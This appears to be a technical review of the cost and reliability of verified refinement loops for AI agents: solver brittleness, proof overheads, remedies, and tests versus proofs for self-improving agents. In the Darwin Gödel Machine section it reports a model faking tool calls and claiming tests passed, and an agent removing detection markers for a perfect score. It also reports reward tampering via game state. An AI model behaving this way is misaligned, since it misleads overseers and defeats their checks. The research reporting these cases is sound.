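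Another general fact could also lead from *f*(0) to *f*(2), in one step, but add 3 to the depth because using it takes more computation. The solver could then reach *f*(2) at depth 2 through the first fact or at depth 3 through the new one. If it records depth 2, it has one step left and finds the contradiction, but if it records depth 3, it has none left and returns "unknown". The recorded depth depends on the order in which the solver explores possibilities, which an irrelevant edit can change.

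A correction by Cebeci and colleagues, included in Z3 since version 5.0, removed 94% of the flips between "proved" and "unknown" among the benchmark's unstable queries. Timeouts fell by only 2%, so brittleness now probably leads to lost time more often than to an unexplained "unknown".

Solving times can vary greatly. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) changed only the order of the statements in queries, which can't affect the correct answer. They ran Z3 and another solver, cvc5, on 60,000 reordered versions with a 20-minute limit. When a solver finished every version of a query, they called the query unstable if the standard deviation of its solving times was at least as large as the mean. When some versions timed out, they called it unstable if the solver succeeded on a substantial share of the versions but not on nearly all.

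Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and where the queries came from. The range was 1% to 29% for queries chosen because at least one solver had timed out on them. Some queries took almost no time in one order and many minutes in another. Where the solver finished every version, slower queries also tended to be less stable, so slow checks and broken proofs are likely to occur together. The queries came from bug-finding tools and a solver competition, not from Dafny or Verus, so the percentages may not apply to those two tools.

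In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (2024), the *Mariposa* team traced 78% of the instability in existing program verification query sets to facts that the proof didn't need. A 6,000-line query for one small loop can contain many such facts.

Brittleness is a minor nuisance in a program with one method, but the risk grows with the number of proofs. If an edit has an independent 1% chance of breaking each of 50 proofs, the chance that at least one breaks is 39%. Dafny checks each method separately, which limits how many proofs an edit can break as long as it doesn't change a contract.

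A revision also takes more rounds than the 4/δ formula gives if failures send the agent back to an earlier stage. In the four-stage example, if a failed proof means that the invariants were wrong and the agent must write new ones, a verified revision takes 9.2 rounds instead of 6.7. If a failed proof sends the agent back to writing code, the revision takes 11.4 rounds, or about 572 rounds over 50 revisions.

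### When the language model is the slow part

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) studied programs that control continuous processes, such as a train's brakes or the coolant in a nuclear plant. GPT-5 wrote proof scripts, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X ran them and reported where they failed. The system proved all five test problems, none of which KeYmaera X could solve with its existing automation. One had taken a human expert three days.

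Each set of four parallel runs took between 17 and 93 minutes, most of it spent waiting for the language model. Based on the reported figures, each call to GPT-5 took roughly two minutes, including the prover's time. In *Quokka*, however, the language model answered in about a second because it had to suggest only one invariant, while the verifier had to analyse the whole program. Whether the prover or the language model is slower therefore depends on how much of the reasoning each has to do.

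Kabra and colleagues also tested what happens as failed attempts pile up. GPT-5 solved two of the five problems when it received the full list of earlier scripts and their results, and all five when it received a summary of the lessons so far instead. The shorter input may not be the only reason, because writing the summary also let the model review its mistakes and suggest a next step. However, on one of the two problems that both versions solved, the version without summaries needed fewer calls.

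The cost of keeping everything grows faster than the number of rounds. If the first prompt has *c* tokens and every failure adds *a* tokens of code and error messages, then over *n* rounds the language model reads a total of

$$nc + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. With a first prompt of 4,000 tokens and 2,000 more after each failure, two rounds require 10,000 tokens and seven rounds 70,000. The number of rounds rises by a factor of 3.5, and the amount of reading by a factor of seven.

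### Overheads of checkers that are not provers

The best-known overhead figures for agents come from checkers that don't produce formal proofs. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested customer-service agents on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Before each action, the agent's own language model (GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B) acted as a verifier and judged whether the action was acceptable. One version of the verifier had the company's policy in its prompt, and the other used general guidelines.

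Checked agents made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls as unchecked ones, and their calls carried more text, so they used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. With GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, for instance, the average call grew from about 2,800 tokens to 3,600 when the verifier had the policy. Checking doesn't account for all of the increase, because the checked agents also had a separate planning step.

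The policy checks' effect on task completion depended on how many turns the conversation could run. On airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% after five turns without the checks and 9.3% with them. After 20 turns, it had completed 22.7% without them and 23.3% with them, so the checks delayed success but didn't reduce it. There was no such delay on retail tasks. GLM-4-9B needed up to 30 turns to reach its best airline results, 28.7% without checks and 25.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A short turn limit can therefore make checks look more harmful than they are.

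Blocking an action often didn't lead to a better one. The verifier allowed up to three attempts per turn and then let the last one through. In all 28 cases where it rejected three in a row, the reason was the same each time, so these retries too were far from independent. Only one of those 28 conversations ended in success.

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger overheads. Adding a single verifier to a single output increased latency by up to 28.9 times and cost by up to 53.2 times. These are the worst results across several tasks and verification methods, not averages. The methods include having a language model criticise its own answer, taking the majority of many sampled answers, and having several models debate, all of which are slow because they make more calls to language models. Checking a small Dafny method uses no tokens, so these figures can't serve as estimates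 of the overhead of a proof.

| Study | Checker | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | UAutomizer, a program verifier | Solving took 22 or 105 seconds on average, the language model about one |
| *VeriLocc* | Z3, an SMT solver | The language model took 0.95 seconds on average, Z3 0.03 but up to 7.7 |
| Kabra and colleagues | KeYmaera X, a theorem prover | The language model's response time dominated runs of 17 to 93 minutes |
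| Sah and colleagues | A language model with a checking prompt | 2.0 to 2.8 times the tokens |
| Ro and colleagues | Mostly further calls to language models | Up to 28.9 times the latency and 53.2 times the cost |

### Which cause dominates?

None of these studies measured all four causes in one loop, so ranking them requires combining the studies' results with the time formula. This example uses the four success rates from earlier, 20 seconds per language-model response, and one second per check in the first two stages. A revision that only has to compile then takes 47 seconds on average. If checks in the invariant and proof stages take five seconds each, a verified revision takes 159 seconds, and nearly all of the increase comes from the extra rounds. If those checks take a minute each, it takes 407 seconds, and solver time makes up most of the total.

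Agents usually write short scripts and policies. When these have simple contracts like the shop's, the extra artifacts are probably the main cause of the slowdown, because the solver finishes quickly and the agent spends most of its time waiting for the language model to find the right invariant.

Timeouts become the main cause of delay when the program needs difficult arithmetic or many "for all" statements, or when the language model answers quickly and leaves the hard reasoning to the solver, as in *Quokka*. A longer time limit adds to the delay, because attempts that time out run for the full limit.

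Broken proofs slow the loop most when an agent keeps revising a large verified program. If the agent instead rewrites a policy from scratch each round, there are no old proofs to break. The growing context becomes the main problem when the agent spends many rounds on one proof and keeps the full record of its failures.

Better language models should reduce the number of rounds. An agent that finds the right invariants in one or two attempts also collects fewer error reports, but the solver takes just as long to check the same program. If results like those of Claude Opus 5.5 carry over to agents' everyday work, solver time and brittle proofs will account for a larger share of a smaller total delay.

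## What makes verified refinement faster?

Developers can shorten the loop without waiting for a better language model. In terms of the 4/δ formula, they can raise the chance that an attempt succeeds or cut the time each attempt takes. Most ways of doing this require extra resources, usually more calls to the model or a person's time.

### Checking before the program is complete

If a model writes a whole program before the verifier runs, a mistake in the first function can waste everything after it. Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues (2024), in *VerMCTS*, therefore had the verifier check drafts as they grew. Their system searches a tree of partial programs in Dafny or Coq (the former name of Rocq). To extend a draft, the model adds text until the verifier can score it:

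- 0 means that the latest part is incomplete, as in `datatype Expr =`, so the model keeps writing.
- +1 means that everything so far verifies. The longer draft joins the tree.
- −1 means that the verifier found an error. The system discards the new text and counts the −1 against the draft it started from.

To decide which draft to extend next, the search moves down the tree from the top, each time choosing the node *s* with the highest value of

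$$p_s\, c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\mathrm{parent}}}{N_s}} + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_i v_i$$

Here *N* is the number of visits to a node and the *v*ᵢ are the scores from those visits. The first term favours nodes with few visits, and the second is the average score. The constant *c* was 3 in the experiments. The weight *p* was 1 for a draft and 0.1 for a "widen" node, a placeholder for writing a different continuation.

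Suppose the search has visited a draft 25 times, going on to its only continuation 24 times and to the widen node once, and the widen node's average is 0. The widen node then scores 0.54. If the continuation averages 0.5, it scores 1.60 and the search keeps extending it. If it averages −0.9, it scores 0.20, which is lower than the widen node's score, so the model writes an alternative.

A score of +1 doesn't guarantee that a draft can be completed, because the part written so far can verify and still contain a definition that makes the final proof impossible. The method gives −1 to a draft that fails, on the assumption that no continuation can fix it. But Dafny lets a method call a helper defined later in the file, so the search can reject a good draft because its helper hasn't been written yet.

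The method raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points over repeatedly sampling whole programs, in a test on 15 small problems with a budget of 5,000 tokens and a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama. Showing the model the verifier's error messages worked worst of the methods tested. That result is now outdated, since error messages produced most of GPT-5.5's gain on VeriContest. Agents can now combine early checks with error messages, as the Opus 5.5 agents did when they ran Lean freely between official checks.

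Checking early requires more verifier runs, which add little time when a check takes a fraction of a second but a lot when it takes a minute. The verifier also limits how early a mistake can be caught. Dafny checks whole functions, so it can't catch a mistake in a function's first line until the model has finished the function.

Wesselink et al. test invariants even earlier, before any attempt at proof. Their tool runs a Python copy of the program on random inputs and looks for states that break a proposed invariant. It also takes states from real runs, changes them so that the invariant still holds, and executes the next step. If the invariant then fails, it is too weak for a proof, even though it may be true on every real run.

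Suppose the shop stopped accepting vouchers, so the prices never added up to more than the payment. In the first version of `Refund`, `r` would then never exceed the payment, and `r <= o.paid` would pass the ordinary test. But from a changed state in which `r` already equals the payment and one item remains, the next pass would make the invariant false. The agent would learn that it needs a stronger invariant that relates `r` to the prices added so far.

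These tests can stop an agent from trying to prove something false, although they can't prove anything. Wesselink et al. reran them on seven obligations that remained unproved after every attempt to make the proof easier for the solver, and all seven turned out to be false.

### Choosing a program that is easy to prove

Two correct programs for the same task can differ in how easy they are to verify. In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) measured this difference on 73 programming tasks in Why3, a verification system that can pass its formulas to several SMT solvers. For each task, GPT-5.5 wrote one contract for arrays and one for linked lists. The pipeline froze a contract once it passed checks against worked examples. GPT-5.4 then wrote a recursive program and a loop-based program for each contract, and every program had to pass 20 tests.

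GPT-5.5 then added the invariants and other annotations, with two chances to repair a failed proof. The number of tasks proved, out of 73, was as follows.

| Version of the program | First attempt | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Array, recursive | 28 | 44 |
| List, recursive | 30 | 40 |
| Array, loop | 21 | 35 |
| List, loop | 17 | 35 |

Recursive programs probably did better because many of the contracts were recursive too. A contract for `Refund` might define the total price as the first price plus the total of the rest. A recursive program follows that definition step by step, while a loop needs an invariant that connects its running total to the definition.

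For 49 tasks, at least one of the four versions verified. The best single kind of program verified for 44, so writing and proving four programs instead of one gained only five tasks. Yu and Martins don't compare this with four attempts at the same kind of program, so some of the five may come simply from trying more often. Extra repairs might be a better use of the effort, since 62 of the 138 programs that remained unproved had only one main goal left. Preferring recursion takes almost no extra work, at least for tasks like these on integers, arrays and lists.

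This remedy also needs the frozen contract, or the easiest version to prove might be the one with the weakest contract.

### Keeping the useful half of a failed invariant

When a model proposes an invariant that is only partly right, an ordinary refinement loop discards all of it. VerIbMC, which Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues describe in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026), splits the invariant into parts instead. Before calling a language model, it runs the verifier ESBMC on the C program alone, then tries simple comparisons between variables and constants as invariants. It includes the results in the model's prompt, sorted into lists of proved, disproved and undecided candidates.

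In one example, *x* starts at 1 and *y* at an unknown value. As long as *x* is at most 10, each pass sets *y* to 10 − *x* and then adds 1 to *x*. The goal is to prove that *y* is below 10 at the end. Simple comparisons give *x* ≥ 1, which isn't enough. Suppose the model now proposes

$$y = 0 \;\land\; (x = 1 \lor x + y = 11)$$

The whole formula fails because *y* could start at any value. VerIbMC checks the two halves separately, disproving *y* = 0 and proving the other half. When the loop ends, *x* is at least 11, so *x* + *y* must be 11 and *y* can't be more than 0. This completes the proof without another call to the model.

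VerIbMC proved 431 of 499 programs within ten minutes each, using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model running on a local server. Fourteen of those proofs hold only if integers can't overflow. The verifier needed no invariant for 114 of the 499 programs, and simple comparisons were enough for another 75.

Pirzada and colleagues tested the benefit by also running a version that skipped the simple comparisons and accepted a model's invariant only as a whole. They report that the full system gained 35 programs with Llama-3.1-8B, their weakest model, and three with GPT-OSS-120B. But they compare the best of three runs of the full system with one run of the reduced version. If the average of the three runs is used instead, the gains are 29 programs and one. The method therefore helps weak models a good deal but strong ones hardly at all. The comparisons added little time, and with Llama the full system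 finished the whole set in 8.6 hours, while the reduced version took 10.

The researchers also tried adding the verifier's raw counterexamples to the prompt. This didn't help and often made the results worse, especially with smaller models, although they give no figures. They think the extra length distracted the models from the list of disproved invariants, which already contained the relevant information in a shorter form. Kabra and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5 did better with summaries than with a full history.

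Another variant used a finer scoring rule than VerMCTS. It tried four styles of prompt and scored each by the weighted shares of its proposed conditions that the verifier proved (weight 0.6), disproved (−0.3) or couldn't decide (0.1). It then used its remaining calls on the two best styles. This variant solved fewer programs in nine out of ten comparisons. A broad search helps little when the first answer is usually good enough, and 65% of the programs solved with the model's help were solved in its first round.

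### Measuring the solver's effort

When a check times out, the timeout doesn't show whether a fact is missing or the solver has too many facts to sort through. Wesselink et al. had Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 use Z3's "resource units", which measure the solver's work, to find the parts of a Dafny proof that took a lot of work and restructure them. The agents couldn't change the contract without a person's approval.

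Hiding definitions was the most effective technique. Dafny can hide a condition's definition, so that the solver can use the fact that the condition holds without processing the "for all" statements inside it. Small separate lemmas reveal the definition only where a proof needs it. In a proof of the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which analyses the paths through a graph, hiding only some of the definitions left 36 timeouts and took 2.1 billion units of solver work. Hiding them consistently removed every timeout and reduced the work to 144 million units.

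Dafny can also check each assertion in its own query instead of in a batch. For the Bron–Kerbosch algorithm, which finds groups of points in a graph that are all connected to each other, this reduced the solver's resource use from 113.2 million to 5.2 million units. But separate queries can repeat work that a batch would share. For Borůvka's algorithm, separate checking made the solver run out of memory until the agents hid part of the context from it. An agent therefore has to measure resource use before and after each change.

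The team verified 37 algorithms this way. Nineteen took one calendar day, and the longest took 123, including periods when work had stalled. Some proofs had been stuck for weeks before the team had the measuring tools. That suggests the measurements helped, but the researchers also changed other parts of the workflow and didn't test each change separately. They also didn't compare this approach with verification led by people, and a person supervised the agents and sometimes changed their strategy.

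### Can a proof make an agent bolder?

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, argues that verification can speed up development, provided that AI can write verified software as easily as unverified software. The idea is that proof could replace months of testing and certification. It could also let an agent try risky optimisations, because the checker would reject any that broke a proved property.

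The main example is lean-zip. Kim Morrison, of the Lean Focused Research Organization, had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean with little guidance. Claude first wrote a readable version that passed the library's existing tests. It then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original:

$$\forall d\ \forall \ell.\ |d| < 2^{30} \implies \mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

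Here *d* is the data, with a size limit of one gigabyte, and ℓ is the compression level. According to de Moura, the limit is a by-product of how Claude built the proof. A faster version was still in progress in February 2026.

Lorica (2026) reports in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that by November, agents had made a series of optimisations and rechecked the proof after each one. In one published benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of test files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust program took 5.77 seconds. Other highly optimised libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory.

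This theorem suits an optimising agent because it describes only what goes in and what comes out. The agent can replace the whole compression method without changing the theorem, though it may have to rebuild much of the proof. Lorica also describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests. Requiring the agent to prove that the database can always return the data it saves would have blocked that change.

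But the lean-zip theorem has a similar gap. A `compress` function that left every file at its full size would satisfy the theorem and be very fast. The benchmarks therefore need to measure output size as well as speed.

None of this shows that the proof made development faster. Showing that would require giving the same agents the same task with tests alone, then comparing development time, the speed of the resulting program and the number of faults. The Rust program can't serve as that comparison because it is different software. The effort was also large, at about 660 Claude Code sessions according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026).

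The claim's main advocates also have a stake in it. Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026) notes that De Moura is a vice-president at Amazon Web Services and chief architect of the organisation where Morrison works.

*log who watches the watchers* describes a separate experiment that fuzzed lean-zip in more than 105 million runs. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime and a way to make lean-zip's unverified archive reader stop responding. Lean's design already prevents most memory faults, so the proof may have contributed little to their absence in the verified code.

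The catalyst argument is most plausible when proof replaces something slower, such as certification of a medical device. A program that an agent writes at test time rarely gets that kind of review, so proof has less time to save. It might still save time by preventing a bad revision that the agent would later have to find and undo.

### Seconds or hours

The studies used different tasks and models, so their gains can't be ranked against one another. The prices are easier to compare.

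| Remedy | Main price | With seconds to act | With hours to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking partial programs | More verifier runs | Useful if checks are very fast | Useful |
| Testing invariants first | A runnable copy and test inputs | Useful for small loops | Useful |
| Preferring recursive code | Almost none | Useful | Useful |
| Writing several versions | Up to four times the work | Only in parallel | Useful, but compare with extra repairs |
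| Keeping proved invariants | Extra small checks | Simple comparisons only | Useful, mainly with weaker models |
| Restructuring by solver effort | Many measured proof runs | Too slow | Best for large programs |
| Optimising under a fixed theorem | Proof repairs after changes | Too slow | Best for code that runs often |

VerIbMC took about 36 seconds per program with GPT-OSS-120B, so even a fairly light refinement loop is too slow for an agent that must act within seconds. Such an agent needs most of the work done beforehand, so the shop could write the refund contract and supply a proved fallback like those in SEVerA. The agent would then try once to write a short program, check it under a strict time limit, and use the fallback if the check failed. If it already had a verified program, it could keep using that one while another process tried to prove a replacement.

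An agent with hours available has time to find out why a proof fails. It should test the invariants first, because restructuring can't fix a false one, and measure the solver's effort only if the invariants pass. Contracts on the parts of the program save time whether or not the agent has hours, because they let the verifier reject a faulty design before the agent runs it.

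## Can tests stand in for proof when agents write their own policies and world models?

Most agents that rewrite their own programs rely on tests rather than proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) instead described an early design in which a program may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

### From proof to measurement

A Gödel machine contains code for solving problems, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function *u*, such as the sum of all future rewards. The searcher looks for a replacement *p′* for the current program *p*, along with a proof that

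$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{switch to } p'] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{keep } p]$$

The machine switches as soon as it finds one. The right-hand side already includes the value of waiting, because if the machine kept *p*, it could go on searching and might find something better. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function.

The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove. Some true statements have no proof from a given set of axioms, and a real machine may run out of time or memory before it finds a proof that does exist. Agents built on language models face a more basic difficulty, because nobody has axioms from which to derive whether a change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. The effect depends on the task and on how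 the underlying model was trained, so a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

The proofs in earlier sections are easier because they only have to show that code meets a contract. Even SEVerA uses measured reward to choose among its verified agents.

Zhang and colleagues test whether each change improves an agent instead of requiring a proof. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets Claude 3.5 Sonnet use a command line and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent, which reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent then attempts 10 coding tasks, 50 more if it can still edit code, and up to 200 in total if it ranks among the best.

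The system archives every agent that runs and can still edit code, whatever its score, and mostly picks high scorers with few descendants for further revision. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have cut off that path.

The best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%, and 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, up from 14.2%. The models used in the search are long out of date, but the gains carried over to others. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the revised agent solved 59.5%.

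The Polyglot results also show a weakness of choosing agents by score. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. One would expect roughly this drop after picking the best of dozens of agents on a small set of tasks, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

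The more worrying failure came in a side experiment, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given long inputs, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. To detect fake calls, they added special markers to real ones and searched for those markers in the model's own text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a call.

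After 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers, so the detector had nothing to find. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that agents cheated this way more often when the code was visible.

Requiring a proof of improvement wouldn't have blocked the change. If the utility function is the detector's score, removing the markers raises utility, and a Gödel machine with suitable axioms could prove it.

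Measurement isn't necessarily quick either. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a compromise in which an agent accepts a change only if a statistical test on separate evidence shows an improvement. If the *k*-th test has a chance of at most α*ₖ* of wrongly approving a change, then

$$P(\text{ever accepting a change that doesn't help}) \le \sum_k \alpha_k$$

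An agent could allow a 2.5% risk of error on the first test, 1.25% on the next, and so on. The total would never exceed 5%, however many changes it tried. But each successive test would require stronger evidence, so the agent would need more trials or would miss more real improvements. The guarantee also covers only the chosen score, so a change that removes the markers could be certified too.

Other systems give agents more freedom to change themselves, though the Darwin Gödel Machine can't alter the process that selects agents for revision. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools during a software task.

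### What the usual checks cover

Policies written by agents often get very little checking before they run. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* uses only a syntax filter and a 50-step trial, although a full episode lasts 1,000 steps. In one of its games, players must clean a shared river so that apples can grow. Claude Sonnet 4.6's first policies for this game earned an average total of −1.01 per step, which is worse than the zero players would have earned by standing still. Three rounds of revision raised the average to between 1.14 and 1.37, depending on the feedback. The measured score guided that improvement, since the filter and trial don't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

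Agents can also tamper with their scores. The ordinary runs showed no sign of this, but when the researcher told Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the system, it found five attacks that worked by changing the game's internal state. Some raised the reward by as much as 59 times.

In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a function that checks whether each move it proposes is legal, and has to try again if the function rejects the move. Illegal moves had accounted for 78% of the model's losses in a chess competition. The researchers ran the finished code ten times on each of 145 text games, for 1,000 steps per run, and every move was legal.

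Checking that a move is legal doesn't show that it is good. With its checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56.3% and lost 38.2% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro across 16 two-player games. So when Lou and colleagues had the model write a whole policy as code, they added the reward *r*, between 0 and 1, to the score that guided the search. A policy scored zero if it made an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5*r* otherwise.

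Code world models get a stricter check. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five matches between random players. The model wrote a Python simulator and revised it until it reproduced every recorded step or the budget ran out. A planner then chose moves by searching in the simulator. The table gives the simulators' percentage accuracy for five games with hidden information. The separate test used 10,000 steps from matches that mixed random players with competent planners.

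| Game | Recorded games | Separate test | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 100 | 99.77 | 4.4 |
| Bargaining | 100 | 98.27 | 23 |
| Hand of war | 100 | 98.14 | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 78.16 | 74.55 | 500 |

Three of the four simulators that matched their records perfectly made mistakes elsewhere. The planners still beat or equalled Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games in the full study, so an error rate of one or two percent may not be serious, depending on which steps are wrong.

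### When a good revision comes before a bad one

A program that passes these checks can still get worse when the agent revises it. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write controllers for six Atari games and revise them after every episode. Over 360 episodes, every program parsed, none crashed and none returned an invalid action. Yet 28% of the episodes scored more than a quarter below the previous one, and 72% scored below the best so far in their run.

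If the revisions had made no difference and scores had varied by luck alone, about 82% of episodes in each 20-episode run would have fallen below the best so far, compared with the 72% observed. The timing of the best controller is more informative. It appeared at a median of episode 5, whereas luck alone would put it about halfway through. Later revisions seldom beat early ones, although in some games an early controller may already have been close to the maximum score.

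Ahmed and colleagues deal with this by saving the best controller. This is sensible, but it has the same selection problem as the Polyglot tasks, because a controller that had one lucky episode may not be the best. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, the agent also picks its best-scoring program, but the researchers then evaluate programs on held-out random seeds and don't show the agent the results.

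### One missing rule

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) asked whether a simulator that matches the true game on every sampled step is good enough for planning. It generally was in small games with complete rules, where simulators that passed this test were also right, or very nearly right, in the positions that planners visited. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín compared one such simulator with the true game in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a planner.

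A harmful fault would have to involve a rule that random players rarely trigger but good players often do. Such rules were hard to find. In Connect Four, random players also reached every situation that a planner could force on its opponent. A small chess-like game from Lehrach and colleagues' study was more promising, because random games tend to end early while games between planners often run long. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if neither side has won after 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins.

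The new rule decided 2.5% of games between random players. Aguilar Martín estimates that it decided about half of the games between planners, but this looks too high, because only 28% and 43% of such games reached the move limit in two other measurements in the paper. Either way, the rule affects planners far more often than random players.

The main experiment used a hand-written simulator that left out the rule, as a stand-in for what a language model writes from incomplete rules. A planner using this simulator scored 0.404 against a planner with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both planners had the true rules, the score was 0.495, close to even. The difference of 0.091, measured over 4,800 games, has a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.117. The faulty simulator was right in more than 98% of the positions its planner visited, so the missing rule would barely have lowered an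 average accuracy score.

Simulators written by GPT-5.4 mini did worse. Of the 20 it wrote from the incomplete rules, nine matched every sampled step, and planners using those nine scored 0.345. When it was given the complete rules, all 20 of its simulators passed, and planners using them scored 0.471. This larger deficit suggests that the nine had flaws besides the missing rule. None of them had been tested on a game that the missing rule decided. In ten other cases the sample included such a game, and all ten simulators failed.

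### How much harm a sample lets through

The harm to expect from a missing rule follows from a short calculation. Call the chance that a random game triggers the rule its *rarity*. One random game misses the rule with probability 1 − rarity, so *N* independent games all miss it with probability (1 − rarity)^*N*. If even one game triggers it, the simulator fails the test and nobody uses it. If none does, the simulator passes and its planner loses the play cost, which was 0.091 here. On average,

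$$\text{harm} = \text{play cost} \times (1 - \text{rarity})^N$$

With a rarity of 2.5%, the chance of missing the rule is 60% for 20 games and 8% for 100. The expected harm is therefore about 0.055 and 0.007. Aguilar Martín's own table uses a rounder play cost of 0.12, which makes its figures about a third higher. For other rarities, a play cost of 0.091 gives these results:

| Rule affects one random game in | 20 games sampled | 100 games | 1,000 games |
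|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 40 | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| 200 | 0.082 | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.033 |

Lehrach and colleagues sampled five games, and a sample of that size would miss a rule that comes up in 2.5% of games about 88% of the time. The language model also had the complete written rules, which gave their simulators some protection against leaving out such a rule.

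The table is based on the assumption that getting a rule wrong harms play just as much when the rule rarely applies. Aguilar Martín offers some support for this. Raising the move limit from 30 to 100 cut the share of random games that reached it from 44% to 7%, while the share of planners' games that did so stayed between 18% and 28%. The harm is also limited, because a planner plays exactly as it would with a correct simulator until it consults the faulty part. The loss in performance therefore can't exceed the chance that the planner consults that part during a game.

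The formula also assumes a single test, but agents often test until they pass. In another experiment, the language model revised its simulator after each failure and then faced 120 new random games. One such batch misses the rule only 4.6% of the time. Over seven batches, however, the chance that at least one misses it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.046)^7 \approx 0.28$$

and the process stops as soon as a simulator passes. Six of 20 simulators from GPT-5.4 mini passed this way without the rule. A refinement loop with fresh tests can therefore be less strict than it looks.

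Finding the fault didn't lead the models to fix it. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and its mini version 54 real examples of the missing rule at work, but both simulators stalled at 95.9% accuracy and neither included the rule. The feedback initially left out the correct results, but all 12 new runs still failed to add the rule after Aguilar Martín included them. In a small trial, Claude Sonnet reviewed the mismatches and concluded that its version "already matched the specification". When the written rules included the missing one, GPT-5.4 mini coded it correctly on the first attempt.

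### Beacon

Games with hidden information need another function, which works out what a player can infer from the moves so far. A test that only compares game steps never calls this function. Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4 write a simulator for a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square, but didn't tell it which square was hidden. The simulator reproduced every step correctly, but its account of what the players could see was right only 2% of the time.

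Aguilar Martín used a constructed game called Beacon to demonstrate that testing the inference function directly isn't always enough. Each of two players has a secret type, 0 or 1, and they take turns until each has made eight moves. Every move has one safe action, which depends on the player's own type and how many moves that player has already made. Any other action loses immediately. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type, and whoever guesses better wins.

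A single safe move reveals a player's type, so competent players always guess correctly and every game is a draw. Random players almost never reach the final round because they have a one-in-two chance of surviving each of the 16 moves, or one in 65,536 overall.

Aguilar Martín then wrote an inference function that is correct until the final round, where it reports the opposite type. The function passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random games. A planner using it lost all 1,200 of its games against a planner using the correct version.

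The test result wasn't a fluke, since 2,000 random games miss the final round 97% of the time. It even supports a valid statistical guarantee. If a program passes *N* independent random games chosen after it was finished, then with 95% confidence its faults affect at most

$$\frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

of random games. For 2,000 games the limit is 0.15%, and the true figure for Beacon is 0.0015%. But the guarantee is about random games, and a competent planner reaches the faulty part in every game it plays.

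Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault. Four of 8,190 checks failed, and the test rejected the function. The planner used the true rules, so an error in the function under test couldn't cause it to avoid the faulty part. An agent that writes a simulator because it has no copy of the rules can't use such a planner, though records of skilled people playing might work instead.

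A systematic search also found the fault, after examining only 17 positions. Beacon is unusually easy to search because every wrong move ends the game, which leaves a single path to follow. In most games, the number of positions grows exponentially with depth.

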